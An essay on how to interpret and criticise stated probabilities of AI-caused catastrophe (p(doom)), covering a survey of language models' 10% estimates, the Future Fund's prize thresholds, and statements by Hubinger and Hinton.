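People increasingly put such questions to AI models, which have been trained on many published figures. On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the models' answers with the researchers'.

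| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5 to 15.8% | 0 to 70% |

The models' answers agree closely on a question that has divided experts for years. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements and thinks they more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train the models to behave. The explanations for 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and other answers may have relied on them without mentioning them.

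Having many models adds little information. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* models provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent models. Nobody can measure the true correlation without knowing the right answer, but models that learned from much the same text surely share many of their mistakes.

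Some of the results fit either explanation. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, as one would expect whether they were reciting a figure or had weighed the arguments well the first time. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, which might mean that they are converging on the truth or their developers used more of the same data.

Other results don't look like simple repetition. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. Models that reasoned for longer raised the upper limit of their range, though not their best guess. 10% is neither the median nor the mean of the survey the question came from. The forecasts on the AIRO website also show that models don't give 10% to every question about AI disasters, though the models there can search the web. Still,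 a capable model might just be better at reproducing what worried experts write, and 10% is a round number that appears throughout discussions of p(doom), including in budgets. I think repetition explains most of the agreement around 10%, and the differences between cheap and expensive models are the part worth investigating.

Experiments could test whether a model that answers 10% is repeating published estimates. Kauk suggests withholding those estimates from a model's training data to see whether it still answers 10%, and checking whether models' risk estimates track their measured capabilities. Developers could also train copies of a small model on text that changes the familiar figure to 2% or 30% but leaves the arguments alone. If the copies' answers change with the figure, they are repeating it. A simpler test, which needs no training, is to ask a model about extinction alone, then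 about extinction or disempowerment, with several deadlines for each. The answers should be lower for the narrower event and the earlier deadlines. A model that answered about 10% every time would be giving the same number for the whole topic, regardless of the event or deadline in the question.

Until someone runs such tests, an organisation may mistake its own working number for independent evidence. Suppose a foundation adopts 10% for its grants and publishes it. Commentators quote the figure, developers train models on the commentary, and the foundation's staff ask a model for an independent check and get 10% back. An organisation can avoid this mistake by counting a figure's original sources instead of how often it hears the figure. It should also keep its working number out of surveys and lists of forecasts, so that it doesn't mislead others. A member of staff who receives a questionnaire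 about AI risk should give a considered credence or leave the question blank.

### What to record with the number

Most of these safeguards depend on a record written at the start. A foundation that adopts 10% might include a record like this one wherever it uses the figure.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Figure and status | 10%, a planning premise and not a forecast |
| Purpose | Dividing the 2027 budget between AI safety and malaria nets |
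| Event | An AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, if the foundation funds no AI safety work |
| Range | 1 to 30%; the board discusses any grant that breaks even within it |
| Other premises | No international agreement to slow AI development |
| Estimates made beforehand | Three members of staff wrote down 2%, 8% and 25% |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2027 |
| Triggers for early review | Governments sign such an agreement; the median expert forecast for this event, now 2%, rises above 5% or falls below 0.5%; anyone wants to use the figure for another decision |

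The status has to be on the same line as the figure, because people copy lines, not tables. "10% (planning premise, 2027 grants)" is short enough to keep whole in a slide or an email. The range protects against false precision and lets readers see which decisions depended on the choice of 10%. The entry for other premises is for anyone who later wants to multiply the figure by another one. If a colleague's project assumes that governments *will* agree to slow AI down, the two figures don't belong in one calculation.

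An expiry date keeps the number from staying in force merely because nobody remembers to object to it. When the date passes, the number lapses, and people who want to go on using it have to adopt it again. That is a small nuisance once a year, but much better than discovering in 2031 that a budget still rests on a number that seemed convenient in 2026.

Triggers are harder to write. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did when the essay appeared. Naming a year in advance is a good idea, and people who are worried about AI rarely say what would make them worry less. But the author admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" precisely, so people will judge how much has changed by whether they want to keep worrying. A usable trigger is an event that two people who disagree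 about AI would both recognise. Triggers should also be able to move the figure in either direction, because if an organisation lists only alarming events, its number can only go up.

When the figure changes, the record should say why. *my ai vibes are shifting* lists considerations that lowered its writer's p(doom) from 5% to 1%, but a reader commented that it wasn't clear why they added up to that. A fall of that size would reverse the decision on any precaution that breaks even at 2%, and a reader who can't connect the reasons to the change can't tell whether to make the same change. A working number can also change because its purpose changed while the evidence stayed the same. The record should say so when this happens, or people will look for AI news to explain the change when there is none.

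### The Future Fund's prize

The clearest public example of review triggers comes from the Future Fund, a now-defunct charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 it published its probabilities for several questions about AI, along with the revised probabilities that would significantly change its thinking, and offered prizes for analysis that moved its estimates that far. It said that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a similar degree.

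| Question | Fund's position | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it ends humanity or drastically limits its future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The 15% could be a considered credence or a working number, and the announcement contains evidence for both. It gives the positions "for the sake of concreteness", which sounds like a working number. A footnote adds that they are Nick Beckstead's subjective probabilities and don't necessarily represent the rest of the team or its funders. But the announcement calls the figures fair betting odds, at which the fund would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against. Beckstead also defends them. He found the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's analysis of the risk largely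 reasonable, thought its conclusion perhaps somewhat low, and said he would change his mind if someone convinced him that its premises deserved different probabilities.

The 15% was Beckstead's considered credence, but it would have been a working number for colleagues who held other views and used it to compare grants. This arrangement is fine, and a careful reader could work out from the footnote whose opinion the figure was. But most readers don't read the footnotes, and the table above this one called the figures "our current position".

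The 15% is also conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, which is easy to leave out when quoting it. The fund gave no probability for AGI by that date. If we assume about 40%, which lies between the fund's figures for 2043 and 2100, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and ends in such a disaster is 6%. Quoting 15% as the fund's p(doom) would then overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

Publishing thresholds was more useful than publishing only a number, because a critic could see that persuading the fund to move from 15% to 12% would change little, and could spend the effort elsewhere. The thresholds were not equally hard to reach. Getting from 15% to 7% takes evidence that favours safety by a factor of about 2.3, while getting to 35% takes evidence that favours disaster by a factor of about 3. For the largest prize, the factors are nearly 6 for safety and 17 for disaster. The fund didn't explain how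 it had chosen the thresholds or which grants would change at each one, so outsiders could not check whether the thresholds matched any break-even probability.

Another problem was who would decide that a trigger had been met. The fund judged the contest itself, so to declare one, its staff would have to announce that they had been badly wrong about a field in which they had already spent tens of millions of dollars. As a check, the fund recruited a panel of superforecasters who could recommend smaller prizes for entries that had persuaded them but not the fund. One reader still thought it odd to offer so much money for changing a single person's mind. That objection matters less for a working number than it seems to, because the number worth changing is the one that governs the grants, regardless of whose it is.

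A threshold on a single number can miss important arguments about how uncertain that number is. One entrant surveyed 42 people about the steps in Carlsmith's analysis and modelled how their uncertainty combined. The best estimate was 1.6%, low enough for the largest prize if the fund had accepted it, but the entrant cared more about the spread. A risk of 15% might, for example, be the average of two equally likely worlds, one where the danger is 3% and one where it is 27%. As with Lohn's triplets, the single figure would not show how much further research could change it. Open Philanthropy, another foundation, later ran a contest on similar questions and acknowledged in its rules that an essay could have strategic implications by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, even if the central estimate stayed the same.

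Nobody found out how well the Future Fund's triggers would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was still open. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Unlike the contest, the probabilities had no closing date. They are still on the web, where anyone compiling a list of expert forecasts can find a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, published two months before the release of ChatGPT.

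## How a critic should read and test a stated number

A critic who reads the Future Fund's 20% figure today can't say what is wrong with it without knowing what the fund meant by AGI, whose opinion the figure was, and what it was for. The same is true of any p(doom). To work out which criticisms are worth making, the critic should first ask which event and period the number covers, then whether the speaker believes it or only uses it, and then which decisions depend on it.

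### Asking the questions in order

Journalists misreported Hubinger's statement within days of its appearance in September 2026. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces the reply. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally thought this more than 10% likely within the next decade. Maxwell adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not state. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but gives the deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. A Chinese report by 凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credits the figure to Coxon.

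Slips like these can change the number a great deal, so a critic who works from the news reports may refute a claim that nobody made. If the yearly risk is constant, moving the deadline for the same 10% from ten years away to the end of 2030 raises that risk from about 1% a year to about 2.4%. The added condition matters too. If Hubinger thinks there is an even chance that companies will adopt safeguards good enough to remove the danger, an overall risk of 10% would mean a risk of 20% without them.

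Once the event is clear, the critic can ask whether the figure is a considered credence or a working probability, and what it is used for. Most of the usual objections apply differently to the two kinds of figure.

| Objection | Against a considered credence | Against a working probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: things this speaker calls 10% likely don't happen 10% of the time | Applies, though only the speaker's record on other questions can show it | Misses the figure, which may be cautious on purpose, but applies to any forecasts behind it |
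| Evidence: nothing supports 10% over 2% | Applies in full | Applies to the range of credible figures, and to the choice within it only if that choice changes the decision |
| Coherence: the figure conflicts with the speaker's other probabilities | Applies to everything the speaker believes | Applies only within the decision the figure is for |
| Sensitivity: another credible figure would reverse the decision | A problem for the decision, not for the credence | Serious, because the planner then needs a reason for choosing this figure |
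| Purpose: no decision needs the number | Irrelevant, since people may have opinions they never use | Fatal |

Shendruk's objection that p(doom) is only a hunch is about evidence, so it has little force against a foundation that uses 10% for budgeting without believing it. But Shendruk also argues that combining baseless numbers from many experts only produces another baseless number. That argument is harder to dismiss if the foundation took its range from a survey.

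A grant-maker may believe that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% and also use that number to set the budget. Evidence that the risk is 3% should change the belief at once, but it should change the budget only if some grant breaks even at a risk between 3% and 10%.

### Betting, saving and having children

The easiest way to find out whether a speaker believes a number is to ask, "Is that what you think, or is it a figure you use?" If the speaker isn't available, or the critic doubts the answer, the speaker's behaviour may help, though the obvious tests of it are weaker than they look.

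A critic could test a stated number by offering a bet, but the result would be hard to interpret. Nobody can collect on extinction, so the person who stated the number would have to receive the money in advance. Suppose a sceptic lends Hubinger $1,000 today, and he repays it in ten years if anyone is alive. At 4% interest, he would owe $1,480 on an ordinary loan. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that he will never have to repay, he should be willing to promise up to about $1,645, which is 5.1% interest. Someone who plans with 10% but believes 2% should stop at 4.2%. The critic would therefore have to detect a difference of less than one percentage point in the interest a person will pay, and people routinely pay far more than that to get a new car. Many would also refuse the loan at any rate because they dislike debt, or accept a bad one to show that they are serious.

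The test works better for high probabilities and short periods. Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years would justify borrowing at up to 55% a year. But he assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so the loan would have to be void if either happened.

In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) asked forum readers whether they lived as if they and everyone they loved might die soon because of AI. One reader, a university teacher, thought there was a high risk of a great threat in the near future but would carry on as before, because he loved his job and his family and had nothing more he needed to do before he died. He added that his parents had four houses in a Swedish forest in case of an apocalypse. Another reader thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years, even if catastrophe or mass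 unemployment was coming. A third asked what living by such a belief would look like.

These answers don't show that the readers were insincere. A researcher who will retire in thirty years might think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Each dollar she saves is then worth 10% less to her, which is like losing about a third of a percentage point of interest a year. Few people would change their pension contributions over that. Even a 50% chance is like losing 2.3 points a year, and the risk of being poor in old age if no catastrophe happens might still persuade her to save.

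Some prominent researchers say their fears have affected their finances. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money aside for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. That makes sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar explanation, but he also expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on such savings. Someone sure that AI would make everybody rich might also stop saving. Someone who expected to lose her job to AI but survive might save more, and a critic who saw only her savings would conclude that she wasn't worried about AI.

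Career choices can mislead a critic in the same way. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone. Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic's expected IPO, while Hubinger stayed and wrote in the same post that he believes the company is trying its best. They disagree about Anthropic, and a critic can infer little from their choices about how their probabilities compare.

A person who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% can be justified in changing jobs because of it and leaving their pension and family plans alone. The new job might reduce the risk, whereas a smaller pension contribution only frees up some spending money, and few couples decide whether to have a child by calculating its expected value. A working number, unlike a belief, is tied to a context, but a critic can't infer that someone is using one just because their p(doom) affects their career and not their pension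 or family.

A better test is to change one thing at a time. The critic can first ask, "Would you give the same figure if the grant were ten times as large and you had learned nothing new about AI?" A working probability may change, but a considered credence should stay the same, or shift only a little if Gao is right that stakes affect people's confidence. The critic can then ask what evidence would change the figure if the grant stayed the same. The answer "None before next year's review" makes sense for a working probability but would be very odd for a belief.

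The figure's history is harder to interpret. A credence may stay the same for years because events matched the speaker's expectations, while a working number may follow the evidence closely because its user set conditions for reviewing it early. So the critic should ask the speaker to explain each change, or why there was none.

### Predictable changes of mind

Joe Carlsmith explains that, contrary to a common claim, a rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result, you should predict that your confidence will rise. There is a 99% chance that it will go up by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is zero. Only the average of your possible future credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is, has to equal your present credence.

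Your credence now should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences you might hold later, which limits how likely you can think it is that you will become much more worried. If your credence is *p* and there is a chance *q* that it will reach *x* times that, the average is at least *qxp*. That can't be more than *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% must think it at most 50% likely that their credence will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. If a sceptic at 1% expects to become extremely worried once machines can do their job, and thinks it quite likely that machines soon will, their credence is already too low.

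Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Those figures imply that if he faced such systems, he would put the risk at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He attributes the mistake to a gap between what he accepted in the abstract and what he could feel. New models kept shocking him even when he had predicted roughly what they would do.

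A steady rise in someone's p(doom) doesn't prove that they reason badly. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think it 10% likely to be big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. After a mile, you'll pass a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you'll see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI to arrive and probably be safe should expect their worry to rise somewhat before it falls. A jump from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign would be harder to justify.

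A working number, unlike a credence, doesn't have to change as soon as you know which way you will revise it. Bratman's builder expects to lower the $60,000 budget as the bills come in, which is fine because the figure was never a forecast. Similarly, a foundation that reviews its p(doom) every January may know by March that it will move from 10% to 15%. It can still wait until January to change the number, since it fixed the number partly to keep its grants consistent for a year.

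The predictable change still matters if a decision will outlast the current number. Suppose that in November the foundation uses 10% when it signs a five-year lease on an office for its malaria programme, although everyone on the board knows that the programme will shrink under the January figure and leave half the desks empty. The foundation has not been incoherent, but it will waste some rent. It should have based the lease on the figure it expected to have in January.

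### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

A critic should treat the number in Hubinger's post as a credence, and probably a considered one given his job. The event is the death of all humans and the period is a decade. Hubinger writes "I personally think", which is how people introduce an opinion, and he mentions no decision that the number is for. The word "earnestly" is weaker evidence than it seems, because it applies to the belief that AI *could* kill everyone, which a person could hold earnestly at 0.1%.

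Objections about evidence therefore apply. The post's only reason for the figure is that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger is well placed to know this. But the probability also depends on whether anyone will build superintelligence within ten years and whether an unaligned one would kill everybody. If these two steps and the failure of alignment are each 50% likely, the total is 12.5%. If each is 30% likely, the total is 2.7%. His reason bears mainly on whether alignment fails, so a critic could accept everything he says about alignment and still ask how he got above 10%.

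"More than 10%" is only a lower limit. It fits someone who thinks the risk is 11% and someone who thinks it is 90%. The critic should ask for an upper limit before using the number in any calculation.

### Hinton's "not unreasonable"

Hinton gave his figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* when the presenter asked about Anthropic's warning. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. 凤凰网 reports that he also thought it would be silly to say 1%. He said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less.

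When Hinton calls someone else's 10% "not unreasonable", he is placing it within a range he finds acceptable, which doesn't mean he believes it. He rejects 1%, allows 10%, and doesn't settle on a number, as one would expect from someone with an imprecise credence. A critic can fairly ask him why 1% is silly if no one can estimate the risk, but shouldn't ask him to defend exactly 10%, which he didn't claim. Hinton might answer that we can't justify high confidence in our safety because machines cleverer than people have no precedent. That argument rests on our ignorance, and people who think the burden of proof lies on those predicting disaster will not accept it.

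Hinton also varies the event and the period. In a conversation summarised in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years. If the yearly risk is constant, that is 10.6% over ten years, close to the figure he endorsed on *Newsnight*. But catastrophic harm need not kill everyone, so the match may be a coincidence. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay by Samin, puts Hinton's figure above 50%. Both could be accurate if the higher number is an inside view and the lower one allows for other people's opinions, as Max Harms's lower figure does. Anyone quoting Hinton should give the date and wording along with the number.

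### From 42.22% to 17.42%

In a third case, a writer publishes an annual p(doom) and shows the calculation. This year the writer assigned probabilities to eleven claims, each of which would prevent doom if true, and multiplied the chances that each one fails. The result was 42.22%, which the writer calls an inside view. To allow for other people's opinions, the writer then gave 60% weight to the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.88% and 40% to the inside view, which produced an all-things-considered figure of 17.42%.

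The writer defends both numbers at length with evidence about AI, so they are credences. The last step looks a little like acceptance, because the writer chose the 60% "for the purposes of having a headline number" and admits that it is largely arbitrary. But the writer concludes that the risk deserves serious attention whatever anyone's exact figure is. Since no decision depends on the resulting 17.42%, it would not count as a working probability.

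As a credence, the stated number is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. If the writer had given the superforecasters 80% of the weight, as in the previous year, the answer would have been 9.1%. The writer also mentions the option of averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 4.9% with the same weights. The two inputs also describe slightly different events. The superforecasters' figure is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the writer allows that "doom" can mean extinction or another severe and irreversible outcome.

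The year before, the inside view was 37.5% and the all-things-considered view was 3.38%. If the writer had reduced the odds of this year's inside view by the same factor, the new figure would have been about 4%. So nearly all of the rise to 17.42% came from changing the method. By Carlsmith's rule, the writer should have given a fivefold rise at most a 20% chance. But the writer now believes the old adjustments were a mistake, and in that situation Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and correcting the number, since consistency with a bad estimate has no value. A reader should take the change as news about the writer's method, not as a sign that AI became five times as dangerous in a year.

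As with Harms's two figures, someone averaging many people's opinions should take the inside view, because the 17.42% already contains the superforecasters.

### When a finding becomes a working number

The distinction between believing a figure and using it gives speakers a way to avoid criticism. Suppose a campaign group prints a leaflet that reads, "There is a 20% chance that AI will kill us all." When a statistician asks for the evidence, the group replies that 20% is only a planning assumption, which nobody should take literally. A month later it prints the same leaflet. The number still persuades readers who take it as a finding, but the group needs less evidence because it defends the number only as an assumption when questioned.

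The critic's most effective reply is to accept the new description and hold the group to it, without accusing anyone of bad faith. If 20% is a planning assumption, the group can name the plan and, ideally, produce a budget that used the figure before the statistician wrote in. It should also withdraw the leaflet, because a premise adopted for the group's convenience gives readers no reason to be afraid. A group that does all this has not evaded anything. People sometimes discover under questioning that they can't defend an estimate, and they deserve credit if they say so and keep using the figure only where they need one.

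Hinton's exchange with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, looks at first like an example of the evasion. In September 2026 Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his figure was not grounded in science. He also called such predictions hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply, given in an interview with the *Guardian*, that he was not predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, reports his explanation that the purpose of giving a number is to show that the risk is serious, although we don't know how serious.

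The charge is weak because, two weeks before Huang's attack, Hinton had already said that nobody could give a sensible estimate and had called such figures wild guesses. He did not present a finding and then back away from it. He also did not retreat to a working number, because he describes no plan that uses 10%. He uses the number to tell other people something, so it is still testimony.

Hinton's bus example shows why his number needs evidence. He says that if someone told you there was a 10% chance a bus would crash, you wouldn't get on it. That is true if you trust the person. But if you learned that the 10% was just a way of saying that crashes are serious, you would want to know the real risk before deciding to walk. At one in a million, you would take the bus. Hinton's argument depends on the risk being near 10%, or at least far above what people accept on buses, so he can't decline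 to defend that claim.

Huang's criticism is also flawed, because a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades can't have turned out wrong yet. Even survival would be only weak evidence against it. If humanity is still here in ten years, someone who put the chance of extinction by then at 10% will have given survival a 90% chance, while someone who thought extinction impossible will have given it 100%. The second forecast does better by a factor of only 1.11. Huang would do better to drop the claim about Hinton's record and focus on the point about evidence.

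### What a speaker owes the audience

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that anyone who states a probability is claiming expertise. Most people without technical training, including journalists, will assume that "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic is an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Gold objects that such an estimate has no track record behind it, and asks people to stop giving these numbers.

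Gold is surely right about what people hear. But if Hubinger had written only that the risk was serious, some readers would have thought he meant one in a thousand and others one in two. They would have known less about his opinion, and critics would have had nothing to test. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers word their public statements to sound sensible but express fear in private. If so, discouraging people from stating numbers would also make it easier for them to keep doing this.

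A speaker can keep the number and prevent most of the misunderstanding by saying where it comes from. In two more sentences, Hubinger could have added that the figure was a personal judgement, that he knows more about the state of alignment research than about what governments will do, and that other well-informed people give very different figures. Shendruk lists 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, Hubinger's own chief executive, and more than 80% for Hendrycks.

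Someone who has only a working probability should take more care to make that clear, because a separate caveat is easily lost, as it was with swine flu. A safer way is to say in the claim itself how the number is used, as in "we budget as if the risk were 10%". Often the speaker can leave out the probability and give the threshold instead: "We fund this programme because it is worth its cost if the risk is above 2%." Listeners can then compare 2% with their own estimate without getting a false idea of what the speaker believes.

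An interviewer who asks "What's your p(doom)?" is asking about belief, so a speaker who has only a budget figure should say they have no considered estimate. If a newspaper changes "within a decade" to "by 2030", the speaker should ask for a correction, at least when the story is prominent.

### Asking for a number to find out why

Samin defends p(doom) for a more modest purpose, as a way to start a conversation. If an employee of a leading AI company says less than 1%, Samin infers that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and explains them. If the employee says 80%, the two of them can skip the arguments and discuss what someone in that job should do. The number doesn't need to be well calibrated for this purpose. Samin's own figure is about 80%, and Samin admits to being very badly calibrated on such questions.

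The defence is partial because Samin thinks the number adds little to a discussion between two people who already know the basics. Samin thinks they should instead discuss how the world might survive, and what is likely to follow if some other event comes first. Samin also thinks the custom of stating a number does harm, because people mean different things by the term and adjust their answers to what those around them seem to think.

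Two people's p(doom)s can show that they disagree, and asking why should then lead fairly quickly to a forecast or a causal claim that they can argue about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives this some support. It used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a well-known optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a well-known pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

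The same study shows why a critic should first check which event a number refers to. Speakers left about 40% of the definitions in their arguments unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts. Two people who say 5% and 50% may argue about the causes of catastrophe for half an hour before finding that one meant extinction and the other meant losing control of the economy. Guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and models had to infer the missing definitions, but the problem is familiar from other arguments about p(doom).

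Samin is too quick to infer ignorance from a low number. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had debated the arguments with experts, and their median for extinction by 2100 was still 0.38%. Koçak and colleagues cite a later project in which opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and still changed their views little. A person who says less than 1% may therefore have already heard the arguments. The quick question can reveal a disagreement, but it can't show who is at fault for it.

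Two people can also give the same number but have different catastrophes in mind. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped, because they hadn't considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, if two researchers both say 10%, one could be thinking of an engineered virus and the other of a slow loss of political control, and they would want to spend a safety budget on different things.

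The question "what's your p(doom)?" works only if the person answers with what they believe. If an employee replies "10%" because the team's planning documents use that figure, Samin will try to find out why they believe it when they don't. Samin's longer version, "how likely do you think AI will be to kill everyone", is better than the short one because it asks what the person thinks. It also names the event, and lacks only a deadline.
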